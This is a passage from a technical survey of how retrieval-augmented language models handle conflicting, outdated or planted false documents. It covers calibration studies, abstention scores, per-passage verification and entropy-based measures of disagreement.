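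In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built DRQA from 568 invented facts about companies, so that models could not rely on outside knowledge. One such fact is that a shop called Lee's Market cut its food waste by 8% in one quarter. Each question comes with a document that gives the current figure, along with outdated, false and irrelevant documents. An outdated document can be identified only by its date, and the only hint that a document is false is its slightly tentative wording.

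Three small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, scored 0% on DRQA without documents, which confirms that they could not answer from memory. They scored 11% to 18% with five documents in the prompt but 7% to 11% with ten, because the additional documents were all distractors.

Li and colleagues also changed how the model writes its answer. The model first estimates the probability that each document contains enough information to answer the question. At each token, the system adds a measure of how clearly the model favours one continuation when it reads that document alone, to give a score for each document. It then shifts the prediction made from all the documents towards that of the highest-scoring document and away from that of the lowest. This raised accuracy to between 17% and 21% with five documents. An obvious weakness is that a false document that states a food-waste figure looks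 just as sufficient as the correct one.

### Newer models and planted falsehoods

Much stronger models can still fail when the false answer is easier to use. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives 100 tasks to research agents, which run their own searches. For example, an agent might have to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the answer, but no single record states it. A second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer.

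| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents tended to stop searching earlier once they had found the direct answer. In some runs, an agent gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved the records that disproved it. Prompting the agents to verify their answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

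This is a harder test than two passages that give different years, because the falsehood can be accepted without any inference, while reaching the truth takes several steps. The size of the loss also depends on the agent software. GPT-5.4 lost 66 points in the main comparison but 48 in a different framework.

Reports on disputed subjects show a milder version of the same habit. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports from documents that took opposite sides, then checked every claim in the reports against every document. About half of the claims had at least one document in favour and one against. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out conflicts barely changed this share for GPT-5.4 Mini (from 51.3% to 50.2%) and slightly raised it for Qwen3-32B (from 53.9% to 55.8%).

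The scoring may explain part of this. If a report says that one source recommends a treatment and another advises against it, the method can split the sentence into two claims and find a document that contradicts each. A balanced report can therefore score as badly as a one-sided one.

### The same two documents in both orders

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) measured what happens to a model's confidence when its documents conflict, which none of these benchmarks shows. It used the dataset from *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), which has 920 examples built from yes/no health questions such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?". Each example pairs a question with two real web pages, one that supports the scientifically correct answer and one that contradicts it.

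Han and colleagues gave these examples to six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered under five conditions: with no document, with only the correct one, with only the wrong one, and with both in each order. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. Confidence was the larger of the two words' probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. The table gives averages over the six models.

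| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Wrong only | 0.425 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Both, correct first | 0.825 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Both, wrong first | 0.714 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

The wrong document harmed the models' answers far more than the correct one helped. With only the wrong document, the models were confident in many wrong answers, and their more confident answers were no longer more likely to be right. With both documents, the models were at best as accurate as with none.

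The lower figure for both documents, 0.714, is slightly worse than a system would score by always answering "no", which is the correct answer in 73.5% of the examples.

All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first. The gap was 19.3 points for Phi-4 but only 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be due to chance. Reversing the order changed 18.6% of answers on average, ranging from 11.4% to 25.2% across models. Because there are only two possible answers, every change either corrects an answer or makes it wrong. Putting the wrong document first lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on average, so it turned about 15% of answers from correct to wrong and corrected about 4%.

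When the wrong document came first, accuracy was 11 percentage points lower, but confidence was only about one point lower on average. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It answered "yes" with the correct document first and "no" with the wrong one first, and its confidence rounded to 1.000 both times.

That example also shows that real documents can contradict each other only loosely. The "correct" page says that exercise can raise protective HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, and the "wrong" one says that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol, so a careful reader could accept both.

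Adding a contradictory document didn't reliably lower confidence either. When a model had only the correct document, adding the wrong one reduced average confidence by 5 or 6 points, depending on the order. But when it had only the wrong document, placing the correct one before it slightly raised confidence in five of the six models. That rise is reasonable, since accuracy nearly doubled, but it means a system can't use a fall in confidence to detect a conflict. Confidence seems to depend on which document the model's answer follows.

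These results may not extend to other questions or models. The 920 examples cover only 81 different questions, so they are far from independent, but the study's significance tests treat them as if they were. The first position also isn't an advantage for every model. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct document first and 81.1% with it second. But Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the correct document second (68.5% against 66.0%), and a biomedical model with 1 billion parameters did clearly better (57.3% against 51.4%).

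Putting the most trusted passage first therefore can't solve the problem, even if the system can identify it. Testing both orders would at least reveal which answers change with the order, and having the model read each passage separately would avoid ordering them.

### An abstention score that allows for conflict

Since confidence was such a poor guide, Han and colleagues combined it with a second signal:

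score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

The risk is the estimated probability that the model is confidently wrong, meaning that its answer is wrong and its confidence is above 0.7. A logistic regression estimates it from the model's confidence, two related measures of certainty, and vectors that represent the question and the documents. In the main experiments, α is 0.5, which gives both signals equal weight.

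Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.70, for a score of 0.125, and another has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.20, for a score of 0.30. A system that can answer only one of the two questions would give the second answer if it used the scores, but the first if it used confidence alone.

Han and colleagues set thresholds on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest, in the two conditions where confidence had worked worst. The table gives selective accuracy, averaged over the six models.

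| Target coverage | Wrong document only: confidence | Wrong document only: new score | Wrong document first: confidence | Wrong document first: new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

The gains reach 33.4 points with only the wrong document and 14.4 points with the wrong document first. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because answering more questions usually means accepting riskier ones. At a target of 25%, the model answered about 22% of the questions in the wrong-document condition with the new score and about 39% with confidence. Tied confidences near 1 may have caused the mismatch, because no threshold can separate them.

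The gains remained where the two methods had the same coverage. In the wrong-document condition, Meditron3-8B answered 22.8% of the questions with either method, and its selective accuracy rose from 26.2% to 61.9%. That is a big improvement, but it is based on only about 42 answers.

Even so, the score didn't make up for bad evidence. Given only the wrong document, the models reached 72.6% accuracy by declining more than three quarters of the questions, compared with 82.4% when they answered every question without documents.

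The name "conflict-aware" is also a little misleading, because the largest gains came with a single document in the prompt, which could conflict only with the model's memory. The detector learned to predict confident mistakes, whatever their cause. Like other single scores, its output can't separate conflict from missing evidence. Belief-function methods try to separate the two.

A more serious limitation is that Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition, so the wrong-document detector learned only from examples in which the document was wrong. A deployed system has no label telling it which condition applies, and if it had one marking its only document as wrong, it could discard the document.

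They also tried what they call a cross-condition detector, which did much worse. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Condition | Confidence | Detector for that condition | Cross-condition detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document only | 0.478 | 0.718 | 0.460 |
| Wrong document first | 0.655 | 0.725 | 0.581 |

The cross-condition detector was slightly worse than guessing when the model saw only the wrong document. It used the same inputs as the other detectors but was trained to predict whether the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.3 from its level with only the correct document. That is a poor substitute for whether the answer was wrong, since the models often stayed confident in their wrong answers. The detector also didn't learn from a mixture of conditions, so its result doesn't show that a general detector is impossible.

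The successful detectors may also have had an unrealistic advantage. The 920 examples use only 81 questions, so the same question can easily appear in both the training and the test data, and the paper mentions no step to prevent this in its 80/20 split. A detector that reads the question could then learn which questions a model tends to get wrong, which wouldn't help with new questions. The study doesn't include a fairer test, which would train one detector on all five conditions together and test it on questions that weren't in its training data.

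## Getting a separate verdict from each passage

A system can avoid the effects of passage order by having a model answer the question from each passage separately. The separate answers also show what the model found in each passage, which a single answer written from all the passages doesn't. This takes more compute, and it can introduce errors if the model misreads a passage or the system misjudges whether two answers agree.

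### From five passages to five verdicts

The system gives the model the question and one passage, and asks for the answer that the passage states or a "no answer" label. The prompt has to rule out outside knowledge, since a model that learned 1932 in training might otherwise give that year even if the passage doesn't mention it. Asking for evidence helps to catch such answers. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) prompts the model to judge whether a single document can answer the question, fully or partly, and to give a confidence percentage and fragments of the original text. A program can then check that the fragments occur in the document.

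For the question about the bridge, five invented passages might give these verdicts:

| Passage | Answer extracted | Verdict recorded |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in May 1932." | May 1932 | 1932 |
| "Opened in '32, it cost £2 million." | '32 | 1932 |
| "Trains first crossed in 1932." | 1932 | 1932 (trains) |
| "The road deck opened to cars in 1937." | 1937 | 1937 (cars) |
| "Engineers repainted the bridge in 1951." | None | Silent |

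Before comparing the answers, the system has to merge those that mean the same thing. *EvidentialRAG* first merges answers that differ only in abbreviation, alias, date format or minor wording. It then keeps numbers or dates separate if they differ by more than a set tolerance, and names separate if they refer to different things. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025) uses a language model to list the unique answers and mark the duplicates.

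Two answers can have similar vectors and still contradict each other, so comparing vectors isn't enough. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives the example of "30 killed" and "47 killed". Its method therefore merges two claims only if an NLI model finds that each entails the other. Without this check, precision (the share of merged pairs that belonged together) fell from 90% to 71%.

The two-way check can also be too strict. "Opened in May 1932" entails "opened in 1932", but not the reverse, so the check leaves them separate even though they don't conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts sources as conflicting if they give different dates or figures for a core fact or take opposite positions, but not if one is just more detailed. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) looks for incompatible claims within the same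 scope and time window, which is why the table records "trains" and "cars" beside the years.

A system should keep the quoted evidence and a measure of strength with each verdict, because the label alone can omit the details needed to decide a close case. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) checks each candidate answer against the conditions in a question, then either counts the verdicts or has a model compare the full reports. Comparing the reports raised accuracy by more than 30 points where counting left candidates tied, though some of that gain may come from the model's own knowledge. The comparison added little when the verdicts had already settled the choice.

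### Asking for an answer or testing one

The procedure so far uses each passage to answer an open question. The alternative is to start with a proposed answer, such as "The bridge opened in 1932", and check it against each passage. *VERIRAG* (2025) includes a prompt for judging whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is neutral, based only on what the text explicitly states.

Testing a proposed answer against each passage avoids the merging problem, because every verdict refers to the same sentence, and a small NLI model can do the testing. But if the proposed answers come from a model that read all the passages together, they may leave out an answer that only one passage gives, since models tend to drop the less common answer. Testing two proposed answers against five passages also takes ten checks, whereas asking the open question once per passage takes five.

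Many verifiers also don't distinguish a passage that contradicts an answer from one that doesn't address it. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a family of small fact-checking models whose training data combined "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single class, "unsupported". When such a model checks whether each passage supports 1932, it returns "unsupported" both for a passage that gives 1937 and for one about repainting. Checking both passages against 1937 as well distinguishes them, because only the first supports that date.

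A system can also combine the two designs by extracting answers from each passage, merging them, and then testing every merged answer against every passage. This can catch extraction errors, but with two candidates it takes 15 model calls instead of five.

### Accuracy and cost of the verifiers

Researchers usually test verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives results from *MiniCheck* for about 13,000 claims, with costs at 2024 prices.

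| Verifier | Kind | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed, 11 billion parameters | NLI classifier | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| FT5-ANLI-L, 0.8 billion | NLI classifier | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| SummaC-ZS, 0.06 billion | NLI classifier | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| MiniCheck-FT5, 0.8 billion | Fact-checking model | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | Language-model judge | 75.3% | $107 |

FT5-ANLI-L and MiniCheck-FT5 share a base model but were trained on different data. MiniCheck's data includes artificial examples that require checking several facts against several sentences, and training on these seems to matter more than model size. An ordinary NLI classifier is therefore a weak choice for passages longer than a sentence or two. Checking can also be expensive, because one response can contain many claims. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that checking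 a response with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

Accuracy has improved only modestly since then. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports leading averages of about 79.5% in November 2026, on a version of the benchmark with an eleventh dataset. On the original ten datasets, the best single model, nimble-v4-max, averages 78.4%, about three points above GPT-4 in 2024. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which their company sells, combines three models and scores 79.51%.

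Costs have changed more. Several of the leading verifiers are "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one of them, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error, but Jev cost about $0.05 per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. Checking one candidate answer against five passages for each of a thousand questions would cost about $0.24 with Jev and $45 with Astra.

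Models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra. This difference matters more than average accuracy if a system uses the verdicts to decide whether it has any evidence. Filtering by Jev's probability helps somewhat. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only the 35% of claims on which Jev was most confident, the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell to 2.1%. But Jev was also wrong on 10 claims for which it reported complete certainty, so a recorded strength of 1.0 doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct.

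Other models err in the opposite direction. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested language-model judges on 300 claims with sufficient evidence, allowing "not enough information" as a verdict. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, but a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on only 156. The larger judge chose "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller one. Over-cautious verdicts like these cause useful passages to be counted as silent, which lowers the answering share.

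### Predicting whether a passage will help

A system can also estimate how useful each passage is without extracting an answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) train a small model to predict whether a particular language model will answer correctly from a given passage. When asked who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba McEntire, Gemma2-9B correctly answered "Linda Davis" from a passage about the song, but gave wrong names from each of two passages about one of McEntire's albums.

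To create training data, they had the language model answer each question from one passage at a time. Each passage then received a utility score:

utility = (accuracy + entailment) / 2

Accuracy is 1 if a larger model judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Entailment is an NLI model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the passage supports the answer. The small model learns to rank the more useful of two passages higher and, through a second training objective, to predict accuracy alone.

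That second objective is needed because very different passages can have the same utility. If a passage fully supports a wrong answer and leads the model to give it, the passage's utility is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. If a passage doesn't contain the right answer but prompts the model to recall it, its utility is (1 + 0) / 2, also 0.5.

For each new question, the small model scores every passage, and the system uses the highest score as its confidence because one good passage is enough to answer many questions. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.9. Across six sets of short-answer questions, this method matched or beat methods that sample several answers to the same question. It did especially well on questions about rare or non-existent things.

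Passage utility also takes much less compute than semantic entropy. With ten sampled answers, semantic entropy needs 11 runs of the language model and up to 45 comparisons between answers, while passage utility needs five runs of a small model. However, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each language model and almost every question set, so changing the language model means training a new predictor.

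The highest score also does not show whether passages conflict, since two passages that contradict each other can both look useful. Passage utility could serve as the strength of each verdict, but the system still needs the answer that each passage gives.

### Judging the passages before stating a confidence

The language model can also write the verdicts itself before it answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NAACL*, train models to judge whether each passage can answer the question, then whether the passages as a group point to one answer, contradict one another or don't help. The model then gives its answer and a confidence percentage.

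The training follows three rules:

- If the passages contradict one another, the model answers from parametric knowledge.
- If some passages are irrelevant, the model ignores them.
- If no passage helps, the model again answers from parametric knowledge.

Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled several responses to each training question and kept only those that followed the rules and had correct passage judgements. For each question, they then chose the remaining response whose confidence best matched whether its answer was right. This left about 2,000 examples, all from HotpotQA.

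The table gives calibration error and then AUROC, averaged over four question sets. For calibration error, lower is better.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | Trained on answers and confidence only | NAACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.70 | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.31 / 0.68 |
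| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.34 / 0.72 |

Putting the rules in the prompt reduced calibration error for all four models but worsened AUROC for three of them. Those three probably became less confident overall without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The full training improved both measures and made the passage judgements more accurate, by about 10% for the first two models and 5% for the other two.

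Training on the same answers and confidences without the verdicts worked much less well, which suggests that writing the verdicts first is useful. But the weaker version also removed the rest of the reasoning, so the difference may not come from the verdicts alone. A calibration error of 0.26 to 0.34 is also still large. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the misleading passages in the training data, and Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real retrieval errors may be subtler.

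The rule for conflicts is also debatable. A model has no parametric knowledge of a company's private files, so falling back on it would waste the evidence. If four reliable passages give 1932 and one gives 1937, ignoring all five seems excessive.

### When separate reading improves the answer

Reading passages separately can make the final answer better or worse. *To Isolate or to Score?* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compares two ways of using a small language model (7 to 9 billion parameters) to handle several documents. In the scoring approach, three copies of the model with different instructions score the documents, and the model then answers from the highest-scoring ones together. In the isolation approach, the model answers from each document alone, and the system groups identical answers and picks one by vote.

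The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The "planted conflicts" questions come with documents that researchers altered to contradict one another.

| Model and questions | All documents together | Random documents, read separately | Best-scored documents, read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, planted conflicts | 13.9 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 29.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
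| Mistral-7B, planted conflicts | 18.1 | 24.5 | 43.5 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 67.6 | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MuSiQue | 14.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

Llama improved greatly, and choosing documents at random worked as well as scoring them first, so its main problem was apparently confusion from reading several documents at once. Exact matching marks a wordy correct answer as wrong, so shorter answers could explain some of the gain, but Lee and colleagues say that a more forgiving word-overlap score rules this out. Unlike Llama, Mistral needed the document scores on the planted conflicts.

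Models that were already good at handling several documents together gained little from reading them separately. On the planted conflicts, Qwen3-8B fell from 60.8% to 58.6%. The paper concludes that strong models get no benefit from isolation, which slightly overstates the result, since Mistral gained six points on TriviaQA from a base of 67.6%.

The full isolation method needs about four times as many model calls as ordinary RAG. The paper lists the random version as needing the same amount of computation as ordinary RAG, which is hard to reconcile with generating a separate answer from each document.

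Scoring did best on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, reaching 30%, compared with 24% for the full isolation method and 12% for random documents read separately. The test had only 100 questions, but the result is unsurprising, because voting cannot recover an answer that no single document contains.

A capable model may therefore write a better answer when it reads all the passages together. The system can still get a verdict from each passage separately, and use those verdicts only to judge how much to trust the answer.

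### How verdicts go wrong

**Different wording looks like a conflict.** If three passages give "New York City" and two give "NYC", a system that compares strings counts a three-to-two split, although all five agree. The isolation method of Lee and colleagues groups answers by string, so it can split votes in this way. Matching answers too loosely causes the opposite error, such as merging New York City with New York State.

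**A date can lose its context.** A passage may say "It finally opened in 1937" when the heading that explains "it", "Road deck", is in the previous passage. The model then extracts 1937 as the year the whole bridge opened. One remedy is to rewrite text so that it makes sense alone. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 did this for the claims in seven datasets and changed 11% to 57% of them, depending on the dataset. This did not make the verifiers more accurate, but each claim in that test already came with its own document. *MiniCheck* predicts that the step will matter for retrieval, where "it" could refer to any of several bridges.

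**A lenient verifier may accept related text as support.** For example, it may accept a passage saying that workers finished a bridge in 1932 as evidence that the bridge opened that year. In Hobbs and Hinson's tests, two low-cost models accepted about a third of all unsupported claims. On summaries of news articles, one of them rejected only 21 of 57 unsupported claims. Many of the claims it wrongly accepted had a single error, such as a wrong time, a wrong quantity or two sides swapped.

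This kind of error can hide missing evidence completely. Suppose none of the five passages contains evidence either way, and a verifier wrongly accepts each one as support with probability 0.23, Jev's rate for unsupported claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one passage is 1 − 0.77⁵, or about 73%. The real figure is probably lower, because many passages without evidence are easier to reject than the near-misses in a benchmark.

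Stricter verifiers make the opposite mistake of rejecting supported claims. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while one of its component models accepted 88%. GauntletScore's rate was lower partly because it rejected fair paraphrases.

**No single passage answers the question.** On a multi-hop question, such as who was mayor when the bridge opened, there may be no passage that gives the full answer, even if the passages are sufficient together. The answering share is then zero. *From Evidence to Judgment* uses the label "partially supports", which at least records that a passage contributes something. It is better to split the question and collect separate verdicts on the year the bridge opened and on who was mayor that year.

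### How small errors create false conflicts

Even a fairly accurate reader produces many false conflicts when it reads several passages per question. Suppose all five passages give 1932, but the model misreads each one as giving a rival year with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rival is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

So 41% of these questions would appear to have a conflict. With ten passages, the figure would be 65%. To keep that figure below 10% with five passages, the error rate would have to be about 2% per passage.

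Real conflicts are less common than that. In the Google results that Liu, Ning and colleagues studied, about 25% of questions had conflicting answers. If each question in the other 75% had five agreeing passages, false conflicts would affect about 31% of all questions, and more than half of the conflicts that the system reported would be false. False conflicts would be less common if some passages didn't give a year, because the model would have no year to misread, though it could still invent one.

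Errors also tend to cluster, because an unclear question can make the model misread several passages in the same way. At the same error rate, clustering produces false conflicts on fewer questions, but each conflict has more false rivals and so looks more convincing.

A second verifier can check each apparent rival. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two models agree. If each model had an error rate of 0.1 and their errors were independent, both would misread a given passage with probability 0.01, and only 5% of questions would have a false conflict. In practice, models share many mistakes. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. If the same factor applied here, about 14% of questions would have a false conflict. Requiring agreement can also discard a real contradiction if one of the models misses it.

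It takes less compute to ignore a rival answer unless at least two passages give it. In the example, two or more misreadings occur in only 8% of questions, and they might not produce the same wrong year. But this rule would also discard a real conflict in which only one passage disagrees, even if that passage has the right year.

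## Measuring disagreement across the verdicts

Once a system has a verdict from each passage, it can summarise the verdicts with a few counts. These counts take almost no compute and separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence, but it is less certain that they predict wrong answers.

### Counting the verdicts

Suppose the search returns n passages, of which k are not silent. For each answer, let p be the share of those k passages that give it. The table shows five statistics for the bridge example.

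| Statistic | Calculation | 1: all silent | 2: one gives 1932 | 3: four give 1932 | 4: three give 1932, two give 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering share | k / n | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Leading share | The largest p | Undefined | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Margin | The largest p minus the second largest | Undefined | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.97 bits |
| Conflicting pairs | Share of pairs of non-silent passages that conflict | Undefined | No pairs | 0 of 6 | 6 of 10 |

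In situation 4, three passages give 1932 and two give 1937, so the entropy is 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits. The maximum for two answers is 1 bit, which occurs when they are evenly split. Each of the three passages that give 1932 conflicts with each of the two that give 1937, which makes 6 conflicting pairs.

When five passages divide between only two answers, the last four statistics all rank the possible splits in the same order. With three answers, their rankings can differ. Suppose three passages give 1932, one gives 1937 and one gives 1935. Compared with a three-to-two split, the leading share is still 0.6, entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.37 bits and the number of conflicting pairs rises from 6 to 7, but the margin doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The answers are more widely spread, but 1932 is further ahead of the next most common answer. The margin is more useful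 for deciding whether to give the leading answer, and entropy is more useful for deciding whether to list several.

The choice between entropy and the leading share may seldom matter in practice. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracked both along 300 chains of reasoning, using sampled answers instead of passages. It checked whether each statistic moved steadily in one direction, and the two checks gave different results for only two chains.

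### Keeping silence out of the dispersion

A single entropy over all five passages is a misleading measure of disagreement if "no answer" counts as one more answer. Situation 2 splits one against four and gets 0.72 bits, although no passage disagrees with any other. Situation 3 splits four against one and gets the same score. Situation 1 gets 0, as if all five passages had agreed.

The reason is a standard property of entropy. If a is the answering share, then:

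entropy with silence counted = h(a) + a × (entropy among the non-silent passages)

Here h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). It measures only how evenly the passages divide into silent and non-silent ones. In situation 2, h(0.2) is 0.72 and the second term is 0.2 × 0, so all of the apparent disagreement comes from the split between silent and non-silent passages.

When every passage is silent, the dispersion is undefined, and a program also has to record it that way. If the program stores 0 instead, an empty result looks the same as unanimous support.

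Other formulas lose the same information in a different way. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, scores how poorly the passages support an answer:

risk = (1 − (supporting passages − contradicting passages) / all passages) / 2

The score runs from 0, when every passage supports the answer, to 1, when every passage contradicts it. For the answer 1932, the four situations score 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The second and fourth therefore look equally risky, although one has a single uncontested passage and the other a direct conflict. An even split between support and contradiction would score 0.5, the same as five silent passages.

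The prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* instructs the model to abstain if every document is irrelevant, but not because of disagreement alone. A system with only this risk score couldn't determine which instruction applied.

### How much five passages can show

Situations 2 and 3 both have zero dispersion, but four agreeing passages are better evidence than one. Suppose that 70% of the relevant passages in a large collection give 1932 and 30% give 1937, and that the search draws from them at random. The chance that all the drawn passages agree, which would hide the disagreement completely, depends on how many there are:

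| Non-silent passages | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that they all agree | 100% | 58% | 25% | 17% |

A system should therefore consider dispersion together with the answering share. Preferably, it should also consider the number of non-silent passages, since an answering share of 0.2 could mean one passage out of five or ten out of fifty.

With five passages and two answers, entropy can take only three values: 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits. In the example, these occur in 17%, 39% and 44% of samples. Their average is 0.71 bits, but the entropy of the whole collection is 0.88, so a small sample tends to understate the disagreement. The fraction of conflicting pairs doesn't have this bias. It averages 0.42, which is exactly the chance that two passages drawn at random from the collection disagree. It still varies a lot between samples, and 1937 has the majority in 16% of them.

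Entropy is also sensitive to a single misreading. Misreading one of five agreeing passages raises entropy from 0 to 0.72 bits, about three quarters of its value for a real three-to-two split, while the answering share would not change.

Five retrieved passages often carry less information than the five random draws these calculations assume, because the search favours some wordings over others and several passages may have copied one source.

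Entropy also can't rank the cases in which every passage agrees, because it is zero for all of them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) makes this point about repeated answers to medical questions. It instead calculates entropy over the reasons given for an answer, since identical answers can rest on different arguments. It also searches for documents that would contradict the consensus, then has the model answer again with those documents in the prompt. For the bridge, that would mean searching for evidence of a later opening date after five passages agreed on 1932.

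### Testing pairs of answers for conflict

Computing entropy requires putting each verdict into one group of equivalent answers, but some answers don't fit neatly into groups. In the earlier set of extracted answers, two passages gave 1932 for the bridge, one gave 1932 for trains, one gave 1937 for cars and one gave no answer. Grouping the four answers by year produces a three-to-one split, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. But the dates for trains and cars can both be true, so a check that compares the full answers should find no conflict among the six pairs.

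Comparing every pair of passages takes more work as the list grows, since five passages form 10 pairs and twenty form 190. *ConflictRAG* uses a first stage that settled 73% of 5,000 pairs without calling a language model and cut the total cost by 62%.

An NLI model's result can also depend on which text comes first. *RADAR* (2026), which defends RAG systems against corrupted documents, takes the geometric mean of the contradiction scores in the two directions. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3. This lowers the score when a conflict appears strongly in just one direction, but it could also hide a real conflict if the model misses it in the other.

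The threshold for calling a pair a conflict seems to matter less. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), which presents another defence against attacks on retrieved documents, tested thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and found little change in its results, because the model's contradiction scores were usually close to 0 or 1.

Measuring how much the passages' texts differ is a poor substitute for comparing their answers. *PassiveQA* (2026) defines conflict as the average dissimilarity between the vectors of the retrieved passages, and gives this signal the highest priority when deciding what the system should do. As with extracted answers, passages that contradict each other can have similar vectors. Vectors can also be quite different when there is no contradiction, as with a passage about the opening and one about repainting.

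ConflictScore, developed by Liu and colleagues, checks each claim in a report against every document. They found that it classified both conflicts and non-conflicts with over 90% accuracy. When they inspected 50 of its errors by hand, 11 involved a document that contradicted itself, for example by rejecting at the end what it had said earlier. Another 6 were plain inference errors, and 5 came from confusing one person or thing with another. No formula applied to the verdict counts can correct these errors, because the counts already include the wrong verdicts.

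### Undecided passages and opposed passages

A passage may not give a single clear answer. If it states that "the bridge opened in 1932 or 1937", a reader might assign a probability of 0.5 to each year. When every passage has a probability for each answer, entropy splits exactly into doubt within the passages and disagreement between them.

Let passage i give answer y the probability pᵢ(y), and give each passage a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. With equal weights and five passages, each weight is 0.2. The average probability of an answer is:

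m(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(y)

Its entropy is −Σ_y m(y) log₂ m(y). Replacing the first m(y) with the sum above gives:

H(m) = −Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log₂ m(y)

For each passage, −log₂ m(y) equals −log₂ pᵢ(y) + log₂[pᵢ(y) / m(y)]. Substituting this splits the total in two:

H(m) = Σᵢ wᵢ H(pᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log₂[pᵢ(y) / m(y)]

The first term is the average entropy within the passages. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the passages' probabilities lie from their average. It is zero only if all passages with nonzero weight give the same probabilities.

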